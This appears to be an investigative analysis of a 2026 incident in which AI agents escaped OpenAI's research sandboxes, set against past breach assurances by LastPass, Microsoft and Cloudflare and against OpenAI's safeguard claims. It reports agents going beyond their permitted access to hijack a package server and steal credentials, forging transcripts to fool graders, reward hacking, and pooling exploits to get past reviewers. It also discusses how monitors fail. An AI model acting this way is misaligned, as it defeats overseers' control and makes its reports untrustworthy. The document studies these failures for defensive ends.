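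CM-4(1) is mainly about software updates, however, and a faulty update does not try to escape. Control SC-7, on boundary protection, fits hostile agents better. Its wording, given in STIGViewer's *Boundary Protection*, requires an organization to monitor and control communications at its outer boundary and "at key internal managed interfaces". Connections to outside systems may pass only through managed interfaces such as firewalls and gateways. Artifactory was in effect one of these gateways, and it failed because agents could take it over. An organization could have such a gateway and still not know whether it works. NIST calls confidence in a control "assurance" and treats it separately from what the control does.

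Control 8.31 of ISO/IEC 27001:2022, the international standard for managing information security, is a single sentence requiring an organization to separate and secure its development, test and production environments. Its companion guide, ISO/IEC 27002, adds that one person should not be able to change both development and production without prior review, which addresses staff as a link between the environments. An organization chooses which parts of its business an ISO 27001 certificate covers, so a lab's certificate could cover its customer products but not its research clusters.

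PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's standard, comes closest to testing for paths between systems. It lets a company leave a system out of its assessment only if an attacker who had taken over that system still could not affect the security of card data. The assumption that an attacker already controls the system is the right one for an agent in a sandbox. Under version 4.0.1, a company that relies on segmentation, meaning that it isolates card systems from the rest of its network, must hire or assign qualified testers to attack the segmentation at least once a year, or twice a year if it is a service provider, and after any change to it.

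A yearly test would be too infrequent for an AI lab. On July 6, the rebuilt Artifactory server rejected three attempts by agents to contact outside websites, so a brief test that day might have found the new restrictions working. About 35 hours later, an agent got past them. OpenAI likewise wrote that companies should continuously use their own AI agents to attack their security boundaries, because small changes by different people can open an unintended gap.

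### What a lab keeps outside production

Most companies keep the assets an attacker would want in their production systems. An AI lab also keeps valuable assets in its research environment, most importantly its models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Together with a model's design, the weights determine what the model can do. Someone who copied them could run the model without the lab's classifiers, monitors or rules, and the lab could not take the copy back.

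OpenAI recognized this well before the incident. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that the company protected unreleased weights by requiring more than one person to approve access, sending the weights over private network links, and restricting outgoing traffic. These measures protect against theft by both people and programs, but the agents in the July incident got around restrictions on outgoing traffic elsewhere in the research environment.

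An agent that controls a test machine doesn't automatically get the weights of its underlying model. The sandbox carries out the agent's commands, but the model normally runs on other computers, which send those commands to the sandbox. To get the weights, the agent would need a path from the sandbox to those computers or to wherever the lab stores its models. Size is also an obstacle, because a large model's weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes or more. The July agents did move a 731-megabyte file from Hugging Face into OpenAI's test environment through Artifactory, so their improvised connections could carry more than short messages.

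In its July and August accounts, OpenAI described what it did with the weights after the incident but did not say whether the agents had been able to reach them. On July 28, OpenAI announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the internal-only research model and restricted researchers' access to it. The technical report adds that OpenAI moved the affected family of models into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing their encryption keys. On August 26, OpenAI promised further controls on access to weights in general.

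These steps don't show whether OpenAI suspected that agents had reached the weights, because a company might take the same steps simply to stop its own staff from running a dangerous model. The report contains one sign that OpenAI's records were incomplete. Staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work involving the model family, but six days later OpenAI found another version still running. A lab that isn't sure where its models are running will have trouble proving that nobody could reach them.

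Training runs are sensitive for a different reason. An agent that interferes with one may change the resulting model. OpenAI found a case of this in the training of the models behind the incident, where an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to write files into the environment that held the original, copied the answer and received a reward. Training then made such behavior more likely.

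A lab's work is supposed to move from research into production. When a lab releases a model, it copies the weights from its research systems to its production systems, and a firewall can't prevent this because the lab intends the transfer. An unreleased model can also influence production if the lab uses its answers to train another model, a method called distillation. OpenAI does not say that it distilled the internal-only research model into a product, but in July it also stopped work on models derived from that model. By the strict definition, a lab's training systems always have a path to production, and customers depend on the checks that a model has to pass before release.

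Those checks depend on graders, such as the scorer that the July agents hoped to deceive. METR found that agents had developed ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful forgeries, all small. OpenAI said that no attempt it observed had altered the logs seen by its graders and monitors, but it may have been referring to different records. If a lab uses a test to decide how much protection a model needs, and the model has falsified that test, customers can end up with weaker safeguards even if no agent has entered production.

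### What OpenAI's repairs change

OpenAI's repairs most thoroughly address the routes its agents took. On July 20 it began to require a small virtual machine for every workload in the affected research environment, and at first blocked all outgoing traffic from these machines. It deleted the private links to WebCache, the service some agents had used to read web pages, and blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers. It later removed Artifactory from that environment.

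Removing the server was a stronger measure than the repair of July 5 and 6, in which OpenAI closed the known routes and put Artifactory back into use. GitLab recommends a middle course for companies that can't do without a package store, which is to block the administrative functions that an ordinary download never needs, watch for unusual traffic, and let the store contact only the registries it serves. The first outside site that agents reached through the rebuilt server was a public bug tracker, so restricting the server to those registries should have stopped that request.

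The measures most relevant to the isolation claim came in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay in force when nobody needs them. It had also designed its network controls so that a single compromise would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks, presumably including production. This protection is limited because the July agents rarely relied on a single compromise and were good at combining several. The technical report sets the more demanding goal that even an attacker who controls an entire research cluster should find "minimal, if any, paths outward".

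OpenAI is vaguer about the other links. Its August plan includes closer monitoring of its identity systems, which would help detect a stolen identity but would not stop production from accepting it. It includes no specific change to the build pipeline or the store of secrets, although agents had obtained tokens for both. Reducing standing privileges may well cover them, but the announcement doesn't specify which privileges OpenAI removed.

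The new controls did not prevent the September 20 escape that California's complaint describes. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the model reached the live internet because DNS, the service that translates website names into network addresses, was misconfigured. Nearly every networked computer relies on DNS, so it is another shared service that a company can overlook when isolating a test. OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the state alleges that the run continued for two more hours.

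OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after this breach. Its November account describes a new control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't built its own off switch. It would have saved little time in September if most of the delay came before anyone gave the order, as the state's account suggests.

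By November, OpenAI had also stopped connecting its frontier training environment to the live internet and had concluded that sandboxes alone could not contain its models. It relies on several barriers, including virtual machines, restricted permissions and separate boundaries for its networks and cloud accounts. Models that it deploys internally need broad access to be useful, so for these OpenAI depends more on their training, system-level safeguards and real-time monitoring. Whether agents with access to both testing and production connect the two therefore depends largely on how the agents behave.

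The best evidence about the new barriers will probably come from attacks on them. In October, OpenAI described having its strongest models attack its own containment to find flaws. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. To support an isolation claim, a lab would have to run the same kind of attack against its production systems, starting from a research machine that the agents already control.

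## What happened when other companies said a breached test system was separate?

Human intruders were breaking into test and development systems long before AI agents did, and the companies they attacked gave assurances much like OpenAI's. Some of these assurances can be checked against later investigations. At LastPass and in one Microsoft case, the intruder started in a development or test system. In another Microsoft case, a secret somehow got out of production, and at Cloudflare the intruder entered through internal office systems. In each case, the question is whether the company was right about which parts of its network an intruder could reach.

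### LastPass, 2022

LastPass sells a password manager that keeps each customer's passwords in an encrypted vault. On August 11, 2022, an alert led the company to an intruder who had taken over a developer's laptop and copied source code. Two weeks later, LastPass told customers that it had seen no evidence of access to their data. On September 15, its chief executive announced in *Notice of Security Incident* (Toubba, 2022) that the investigation was complete and that the development environment was "physically separated from, and has no direct connectivity to, our Production environment".

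LastPass had evidence for its claim. It had investigated with the security company Mandiant and found intruder activity on only four days. The development environment contained no customer data, and developers could not move their own code into production. LastPass had also checked its source code and production software for tampering and found none.

But an intruder had started copying customers' data six days before LastPass made the announcement. According to *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), from Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the intruder copied the company's backup database between August 19 and September 22. LastPass told customers on November 30 that an intruder had reached some of their information, and on December 22 that this included a backup of their vaults. The passwords inside were still encrypted, and the ICO saw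 no evidence that anyone had read them. The intruder did get readable email addresses for about 1.6 million people in Britain alone.

To get the backups, the intruder needed three secrets:

- the key that protected the backups, of which an encrypted copy was in the stolen source code;
- another key to decrypt that copy, which four senior engineers kept in their own LastPass vaults;
- an access key for the Amazon cloud storage where LastPass kept the backups.

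On August 12, the day after the alert, an intruder got into the home computer of one of those four engineers through a flaw in Plex, a program for streaming films and music. Software that recorded keystrokes captured the engineer's master password, which the intruder used to get the two missing secrets from the vault.

LastPass had tried to make the stolen source code useless. It replaced the secrets that an intruder could read directly, and between August 16 and 18 it replaced the Amazon access keys too. It didn't replace the encrypted backup key because it believed nobody outside could decrypt it. Replacing the access keys didn't help, presumably because the engineer's vault, which the intruder exported on August 20, also held the new ones.

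The attacker thus reached the customers' data through a stolen credential and an employee who could decrypt it. This required no network connection between development and production, so LastPass's statement that the two were physically separate may have been accurate. The backups also weren't part of what LastPass called production. In March 2023, Toubba (2023) still wrote in *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* that neither incident was caused by unauthorized access to production systems. A company's isolation claim can therefore be true even when an attacker has copied customer data from backups that the claim doesn't cover.

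LastPass's claim that the August incident had involved no customer data also remained correct, because the company counted the two break-ins as separate incidents. However, information from the August break-in had made the second one possible. The ICO lacked evidence to confirm that the same intruder was behind both.

### Microsoft and Midnight Blizzard, 2024

On January 12, 2024, Microsoft discovered that Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the American and British governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, had been reading its corporate email. A week later, Microsoft (2024) announced that the group had guessed the password of an old, non-production test account in late November and used it to reach a very small percentage of staff email accounts, including those of senior leaders and security staff. Microsoft said there was no evidence "to date" that the group had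 accessed customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems.

The evidence came from logs of mail system activity that investigators had been studying for a week. Microsoft was more careful than LastPass in its wording, because it reported what investigators had found and did not say that the intruders had no way to go further.

In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that Midnight Blizzard was using information from the stolen emails to break into other systems, and had reached some of the company's source code and internal systems. Some of the emails contained secrets shared between Microsoft and its customers. Microsoft still had no evidence that the intruders had compromised the customer-facing systems it hosts, but it did not repeat January's broader assurance about production and AI systems. In *Mitigating the Significant Risk from Nation-State Compromise of Microsoft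 Corporate Email System*, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to examine the stolen correspondence and reset compromised credentials.

The January statement may have been accurate when it was made, because the intruders could have reached the source code afterwards. Customers could still have been too reassured by it, because the intruders already had the emails and nobody had finished working out what the secrets in them would give access to.

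A test application's permissions let the attackers reach Microsoft's corporate environment. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) explains that the test account had no multifactor authentication, so a password was enough to log in. The group then took over an old test application that had elevated access to the corporate environment, and used it to give its own new applications a role that allowed access to mailboxes. Microsoft added that its current policies would require multifactor authentication if a team set up the same test environment today. The rules for new test systems had improved, but this old one kept its weak login and powerful application. A company could easily miss such a system if it reviewed only the ones it still used.

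### Microsoft and Storm-0558, 2023

In May 2023, a China-linked group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group forged login tokens using a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Here the separation failed in the other direction, because outsiders had obtained a production secret.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 6, 2023) described the company's production environment as "highly isolated and restricted" and said the key had left it through a chain of errors. By its account, a signing system crashed in April 2021 and produced a crash dump, a file that records what a program had in memory. A software fault left the key in the file. Staff moved the file to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate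 network, where the group reached it through an engineer's account.

Microsoft acknowledged that it no longer had logs that could show the theft, and called the crash dump only the most probable route. But it presented the key's presence in the dump as a finding. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that Microsoft had no evidence of this and had established only that it was technically feasible. The Board, which brought together US officials and industry experts to study major attacks, also reports that Microsoft was pursuing 46 hypotheses about the theft.

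Microsoft realized soon after publication that its account was inaccurate, and told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November. It corrected the public version on March 12, 2024, more than six months after publishing it. Microsoft had argued that the errors were not material, but the Board disagreed, because a company that doesn't know how a key left its systems can't know whether it has closed the route. Customers who believed the September explanation would have thought Microsoft had found the gap and fixed it. Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that the key left through operational errors and that the group found it in a debugging environment, but the Board concluded that Microsoft does not know how or when the theft happened.

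How the key left production is therefore unknown. Microsoft did find out why a key meant only for consumer accounts opened government mailboxes. It had separate keys for consumer and business accounts but had begun publishing them at one shared address, and the mail system's developers wrongly assumed that a standard software library checked which kind of account a key was for. As a result, the mail system accepted either kind of key.

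The US State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the break-in. The department noticed unusual access to its mail using detailed logs that were available only with a more expensive license. If it hadn't, Microsoft might have had no evidence of an intrusion for some time longer.

### Cloudflare, 2023 to 2024

Cloudflare runs a network that delivers and protects other companies' websites. In October 2023, attackers broke into Okta, which manages logins for Cloudflare and many other companies, and used what they found there to enter Cloudflare's systems. Cloudflare announced that it had identified the full extent of the breach and contained it, and that its security architecture had helped prevent any impact on customers.

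The containment was incomplete. The theft at Okta had exposed thousands of Cloudflare's credentials, and Cloudflare failed to replace four because it wrongly believed they were not in use. In mid-November an intruder used those four to enter Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug database, and later its source code. Cloudflare counts these systems as production, although they are tools for its own staff, so this was not a breach of a test environment. The intruder also tried and failed to get from there into a data center in São Paulo that was not yet in service.

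Cloudflare detected the intruder on November 23 and published its account early the next year. In it, Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, wrote that the event had affected no customer data or systems. By then Cloudflare had

- replaced every production credential, more than 5,000 in all;
- examined 4,893 systems for signs of intrusion;
- reinstalled the software on every machine in its global network and restarted them;
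- physically separated its test and staging systems;
- brought in CrowdStrike to investigate independently.

It also sent the São Paulo equipment back to the manufacturers for inspection. They found nothing, and Cloudflare replaced the hardware anyway.

CrowdStrike found no activity that Cloudflare had missed. That is good evidence, but Cloudflare chose the investigator and reported the result itself, and no public body examined the case as the Board examined Microsoft's. According to Prince and colleagues, the logs showed that the intruder tried and failed to reach the build system, the release system and the network's configuration. The firewalls and access rules had therefore been tested by a real intruder inside the company's systems, which is more useful evidence for customers than a network diagram.

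### Which assurances held

Each company had to say something before it knew everything. The table sets what it had not yet established beside what came out later.

| Assurance | What the company had not established | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|
| LastPass, September 2022 | Whether an intruder could decrypt the stolen backup key | An intruder was already copying customer backups |
| Microsoft, September 2023 | Whether any crash dump had contained the signing key | Microsoft found no such dump and corrected its account |
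| Cloudflare, October 2023 | Whether four exposed credentials still worked | An intruder used them the next month |
| Microsoft, January 2024 | What the secrets in the stolen email would open | The intruders reached source code and internal systems |
| Cloudflare, early 2024 | Whether the intruder had taken 76 source code repositories out of the network | CrowdStrike found no activity that Cloudflare had missed |

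The time each company had to investigate doesn't explain the difference. LastPass made its claim five weeks after detecting the intruder, and Microsoft published its crash-dump explanation nearly twelve weeks after the State Department's warning. Outside help doesn't explain it either, because Mandiant was helping LastPass.

In its second response, Cloudflare instead assumed the worst about whatever it could not find out. It couldn't tell whether the intruder had taken the 76 repositories, so it treated them all as stolen. A few contained encrypted secrets, and Cloudflare replaced these immediately even though the encryption was strong. LastPass had faced almost the same choice about its backup key and had trusted the encryption.

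Cloudflare's October failure shows how complete such a response has to be. The company replaced nearly all of the exposed credentials, but the four it missed were enough to let an intruder in. A company that replaces only the credentials it thinks are dangerous has to know what each one opens, and Cloudflare was wrong about that in October. Replacing all of them removes the need to know this, but it takes a lot of work, and was Cloudflare's highest priority for over a month.

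By this standard, OpenAI's claim about the impact would be more convincing if it had said whether it replaced the secrets that agents read on July 19. LastPass could also truthfully say that its first incident touched no customer data, but the danger came from what the intruder had taken.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

These cases don't show that most such assurances turn out to be wrong. They are well known largely because something went wrong after the company had spoken, or because the victims were important. A company that contains a small breach in a test system may never announce it, and if it does, few people will remember.

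News reports of failed assurances can't establish how often such assurances fail, because they don't show how many were given. Three failures would be half of six assurances but only 1 percent of 300. Some failures have also probably gone undiscovered, which would make the true rate higher than the known cases suggest. Microsoft lacked the logs to show how its key had left its systems, and a company with worse logs might not learn that it had lost a key.

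The cases do refute particular arguments. LastPass alone is enough to show that "no direct connectivity" doesn't mean "no way to reach customer data".

### How AI agents differ from these intruders

The human intruders often waited a long time before using a stolen secret. Cloudflare's waited almost four weeks after the Okta theft before starting to probe, and later paused for several days. A company that replaced its credentials promptly had a fair chance of finishing in time. But in July 2026, agents were running commands on a production server the day after an agent posted working Hugging Face credentials on the message board. LastPass finished replacing its Amazon keys a week after its alert, which would have been much too slow against those agents. People can also act quickly, though. The break-in at the LastPass engineer's home came a day after the alert.

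The number of agents also matters. In about nine days, Cloudflare's intruder opened 202 wiki pages, 120 code repositories and 36 of some two million bug reports, choosing those that described how the network worked. Microsoft thinks Storm-0558 limited its targets to reduce the chance of detection. Hundreds of agents working at once can be less selective, because they can try many secrets on many systems and share whatever works. A forgotten credential that a human intruder might never test is therefore more dangerous when agents have it.

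A lab has two advantages over these companies. OpenAI could stop its agents by ending the runs, while Microsoft had no way to switch off Storm-0558. A lab can also keep a transcript of every command its agents give, and a record like that would have answered many of the Board's questions about Microsoft's signing key. Neither advantage helps with secrets that have already leaked, such as the signing key that the July 19 agents got from earlier runs.

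## Would production safeguards have prevented the incident?

OpenAI had transcripts of the incident, so it could run its production safeguards on them and see what the safeguards flagged. LastPass and Microsoft could not do this. OpenAI could also give the same kind of hacking task to other agents, this time with a product's instructions in place.

OpenAI supports the safeguards claim with four results of this kind, which it published in August. They cover the product harness and system prompt, auto-review, the classifiers, and chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI does not report the number of runs or the margin of error for any of them. METR did not check them, because it had agreed with OpenAI to leave the effectiveness of safeguards out of its investigation.

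### The hundredfold drop

After the incident, OpenAI built a new evaluation that measures how often agents working on ExploitGym tasks compromise infrastructure outside the task. It compared the light, generic system prompts it uses to test research models with a product's harness and system prompt. OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the product's harness and prompt.

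The technical report describes this result in two different ways. In one passage it names the ChatGPT harness, as does the companion piece. In a later passage it names the Codex harness, calls the experiments preliminary, and says the tendency can fall to less than one percent relative to the baseline. That means less than a hundredth of the baseline rate, not that fewer than 1 percent of agents misbehaved. OpenAI may have tested both products and got similar results, or it may have described one experiment under two names. If the ChatGPT harness gave agents fewer tools, they may have done less damage because they were less able to, and the result would be weak evidence about Codex.

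OpenAI also doesn't say which model it tested. It probably didn't test the internal-only research model that drove the attack, because it shut that model down in late July. GPT-5.6 Sol would have been a natural choice and is more relevant to customers. But a result for Sol would not show that the same prompt would have restrained the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent.

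A prompt could plausibly make a large difference. The Codex prompt encourages agents to stay within bounds, and some of the July agents already had doubts. Others read the message board and refused to take part. A clear instruction might have led more of them to refuse. However, METR reports that the ExploitGym instructions already told agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that they would otherwise fail. Many agents responded by looking for ways to hide how they had got the answer.

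### Replaying the incident

Codex normally confines an agent to a sandbox and asks the user for approval before the agent does anything outside it. With auto-review, a second model approves or rejects these requests instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked inside OpenAI. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and went ahead without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. After four of the rejections, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

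The OpenAI team also tested the reviewer on artificial examples of dangerous requests. The reviewer rejected 90.3 percent of those in which an agent had overreached, for instance by weakening security or deleting something irreversibly, and 99.3 percent of those in which text planted by an attacker had misled the agent. The second figure is encouraging because the July agents were quick to follow messages from strangers.

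OpenAI ran auto-review on a set of transcripts from the incident and found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. The attack took many steps, so blocking even some of them might have stopped an agent. But OpenAI doesn't say how many transcripts it used, how it chose them, which dangerous actions auto-review missed, or how many harmless actions auto-review flagged.

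The reviewer may also not have received the same information in this replay as it would in a product. In Codex, it receives only requests to act outside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model may do harm inside the sandbox that never reaches the reviewer. The July agents began by sending requests to Artifactory, which their sandbox allowed them to contact. Codex's default settings block network access, so a similar request there would need approval. But if a customer had already allowed the agent to contact the customer's package server, the request might never reach the reviewer. OpenAI doesn't say whether it gave the reviewer every command in the transcripts or only those that would have needed approval.

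OpenAI reports that the classifiers would have flagged the models' high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe, but it gives no detection rate. METR thought classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though it did not test this. When METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts, they ran into trouble with the classifiers and needed OpenAI to switch them off.

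The classifiers would therefore probably have stopped an ordinary customer from running ExploitGym, which is a good reason to doubt that the July incident could have happened in the same form in ChatGPT. But ExploitGym is easy to recognize as hacking, and an agent can also turn to hacking during innocent work. In one of OpenAI's training runs, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site's interface didn't allow that. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take full control of the machine, and changed the time. Nothing in the task itself was suspicious, so a classifier would have to detect the danger in the agent's own commands. OpenAI reports no test of the classifiers on cases like this.

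A replay also can't show what an agent would have done after a safeguard stopped it. This may make the safeguard look worse than it is, because a reviewer that blocks an agent's first dangerous step may never have to judge later ones. It may also make the safeguard look better than it is, because the blocked agent could have tried something else. For example, after OpenAI repaired Artifactory in early July, agents found a new way out within two days.

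The July agents also worked hard to deceive an examiner that didn't exist. METR found that at least 20 percent of the agents in its dataset were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Agents that knew about a real reviewer might have tried to deceive it too. Codex limits such attempts by stopping an agent after repeated rejections. But OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues write that customers shouldn't treat the reviewer as a guarantee of security.

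### An alert more than a day earlier

According to OpenAI, the chain-of-thought monitoring it had in place by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI describes these monitors as part of its own model development, so the result suggests that OpenAI could have caught the agents by monitoring its research better, but it doesn't show that a customer's agent would have set off an alarm in July.

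OpenAI had also used the incident to improve the monitors, so that they would catch more of this behavior. The monitors should therefore do well when tested on the same incident. A bad result would have been alarming, but a good one is only weak evidence that they would catch the next incident. The escape of September 20 was a fairer test because it came later, and the monitors' quick alert is good evidence that they can detect new cases.

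An alert "more than a day" before the Hugging Face breach could also have come after considerable damage elsewhere. Agents were already running code in another company's application on Modal about 44 hours before a Hugging Face server first disclosed its credentials. An alert 30 hours before the breach, for example, would have come in time for Hugging Face but too late for Modal's customer. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, and in June they had let the run continue after one. Their response would depend partly on how often the monitor raises false alarms, which are likely because hacking exercises are full of behavior that looks like misconduct. OpenAI doesn't report the false alarm rate, and without it, catching this run doesn't show that the monitor can tell real misconduct from ordinary test behavior.

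The July agents were easy to monitor in one respect, because they wrote openly about cheating and hacking, but later models may not. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports safety test results, OpenAI says it is concerned about the trend in how well monitors can use a model's written reasoning, and that it needs ways to check models beyond reading that reasoning.

### What a hundredfold reduction leaves

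Even if the hundredfold figure is accurate, its practical value depends on how often agents misbehave without the safeguards and how many agents a company runs. OpenAI has not published the rate of misbehavior without safeguards. If it were 3.5 percent, a hundredfold cut would leave 0.035 percent, or about one run in 2,900. This illustrative rate assumes that 700 out of 20,000 agents joined the July attack, but METR says only that there were tens of thousands of agents.

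If each run has a probability *p* of going wrong and the *n* runs are independent, the expected number of bad runs is *np*, and the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the illustrative rate, this gives:

| Runs | Expected bad runs without safeguards | Expected bad runs after a hundredfold cut | Chance of at least one after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 0.035 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 35 | 0.35 | 30% |
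| 10,000 | 350 | 3.5 | 97% |
| 100,000 | 3,500 | 35 | Almost 100% |

A company with 10,000 runs would avoid nearly all of the bad ones but still almost certainly have some. To bring the chance of even one bad run down to 1 percent, it would need safeguards that cut the rate about 35,000-fold. The starting rate matters just as much. If only 0.1 percent of runs went wrong without safeguards, a hundredfold cut would leave about a 10 percent chance of even one bad run in 10,000.

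The hundredfold figure could be quite uncertain, because a test may find no cases of a rare event even though the true rate isn't zero. The usual upper bound, at 95 percent confidence, is the rate *p* at which *n* runs would still produce no cases 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*. Zero cases in 300 runs are therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 1 percent.

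Suppose OpenAI saw 35 bad runs in 1,000 with its light prompts and none in 1,000 with the product's harness. The true rate with the harness could still be as high as 0.3 percent, so even if the true rate with light prompts were known to be exactly 3.5 percent, the results would show only that the reduction was at least about twelvefold. To show a hundredfold reduction from that baseline, OpenAI would need about 8,600 runs with the harness and no bad ones.

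AISI published the kind of numbers that OpenAI left out. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs of seven models with their misuse filters off and found 19 out-of-scope actions in ten of the runs, or about 8 percent. If safeguards cut that rate a hundredfold, another 122 runs would have about a 90 percent chance of containing no such action. But finding none in 122 runs would also be compatible with a true rate of up to 2.5 percent.

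### When agents share what they find

These calculations assume that runs don't affect each other. In July they did, because the agents shared their discoveries on the message board. An agent that found the board didn't have to think of attacking Hugging Face or look for credentials, because others had already done both.

The number of bad runs then depends on how many agents start misbehaving on their own and how many others each misbehaving agent draws in. If the 3.5 bad runs from the table are the ones that start on their own, and each misbehaving agent draws in an average of 0.5 others, the expected total is 7. At an average of 0.9, the expected total is 35. At an average of one or more, the misconduct can spread until no agents are left to join.

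Production safeguards may well also reduce the spread of an attack from one agent to others. An agent instructed to stay within bounds is presumably less willing to join an attack, and auto-review did well against planted messages. But an evaluation that runs every agent alone measures only how often agents start an attack. OpenAI doesn't say whether its new evaluation included a message board showing other agents' discoveries.

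Sharing can also help agents get past a reviewer. Suppose a break-in takes three dangerous steps and the reviewer misses one in ten at random. An agent working alone would get all three past the reviewer about once in 1,000 attempts. If agents share their results, one can get the first step through and post the stolen password, and another can start from there. With 100 agents trying each step, the reviewer will almost certainly miss each step at least once.

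Stopping an agent after repeated rejections is less effective when agents work as a group. METR describes agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own runs because the results would help the others. Safeguards would therefore have to both stop an agent and remove what it has left behind.

Sharing can lower the chance that a test has any misconduct, because the same average number of bad runs is clustered in fewer tests. But it also makes clean tests less reassuring, because a company could see many of them and then have one in which hundreds of agents misbehave. Ten thousand agents that can all write to the same server may give a tester little more evidence than a single independent trial. In that case, the *n* in 3/*n* should be the number of separate groups, which is usually far smaller than the number of agents.

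### Customers without the standard safeguards

OpenAI measured the hundredfold drop with its own harness and system prompt, but many customers don't use them, because developers who build on OpenAI's models can write their own. The classifiers may still screen these developers' requests, but the hundredfold figure doesn't apply to their agents.

Even Codex users don't all have the same protection. Trębacz and colleagues report that some choose Full Access mode, in which the sandbox enforces no rules, because they are tired of approving requests. They also found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had given Codex standing permission to run any command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. OpenAI introduced auto-review partly to give such users a safer alternative, and by the end of April it accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app within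 the company. OpenAI gives no such figure for customers.

The largest differences are in OpenAI's programs for security professionals, who often need help with work that the classifiers block. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced in April that the company was expanding such a program to thousands of people and hundreds of teams. In May, OpenAI described the program's safeguards for GPT-5.5 as "more precise" than the standard ones. The terms announced in August go further. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), there are two levels of access:

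- Daybreak Blue gives approved users GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level guardrails that screen hacking requests.
- Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with additional training for security work. It completed 95 percent of a set of advanced hacking requests, compared with 2 percent for Sol under Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI checks these users' identities, restricts what they may use the models for and monitors their use. It "strongly" encourages those who use Codex to turn on auto-review, but does not require it. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026), customers can also use both levels through Amazon's cloud.

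A security company could therefore run GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models from the July attack, through Daybreak Blue in its own harness, without the classifiers, OpenAI's product prompt or auto-review. OpenAI cited the absence of these three protections when it said that the July test did not reflect production. This customer's production system would lack them too, which makes it much more like the test.

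Production use would still differ from OpenAI's test in some ways. Sol itself refuses most advanced hacking requests, although this doesn't show whether it would hack something without being asked. Few customers would run tens of thousands of agents, or let them reason for as long as OpenAI did. OpenAI also advises Daybreak users to keep agents away from sensitive systems and the open internet and to test their sandboxes regularly. This advice is sensible, but it leaves customers responsible for containing the agents, which OpenAI failed to do in July. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry more risk from both misuse and misalignment.

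Some customers can also get around the standard classifiers without permission. The Decoder reports that AISI researchers took six hours to develop a method that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious hacking request they tried, including tasks that took an agent many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The test means that an agent can end up running without effective classifiers in an ordinary customer account. It isn't evidence that a model would evade the classifiers by itself, because people were trying to misuse the model.

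OpenAI has since added a safeguard that depends less on customers' choices. According to the safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the company looks for signs of misalignment in all external use of the model that involves tools. OpenAI also reports that, in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as Sol. Without the number of flags, readers cannot tell how often either model misbehaved.

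### Several safeguards at once

OpenAI doesn't expect any one safeguard to work every time. In its technical report, it recommends several independent controls, so that agents would have to defeat all of them. If three safeguards each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions and their failures are unrelated, 0.1 percent of those actions get past all three.

OpenAI is probably right about this particular attack in a product with its standard settings. The July test lacked the classifiers, product prompt and auto-review that such a product would have. The attack lasted for days and involved hundreds of agents that discussed it openly, so at least one of these safeguards would likely have interrupted it.

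The argument is weaker for other attacks because the safeguards may fail together. Classifiers, auto-review and chain-of-thought monitors all use models to judge what another model is doing. If all three classify the same 1 percent of dangerous actions as harmless, the combination will miss at least 1 percent, compared with 0.1 percent if their failures were unrelated.

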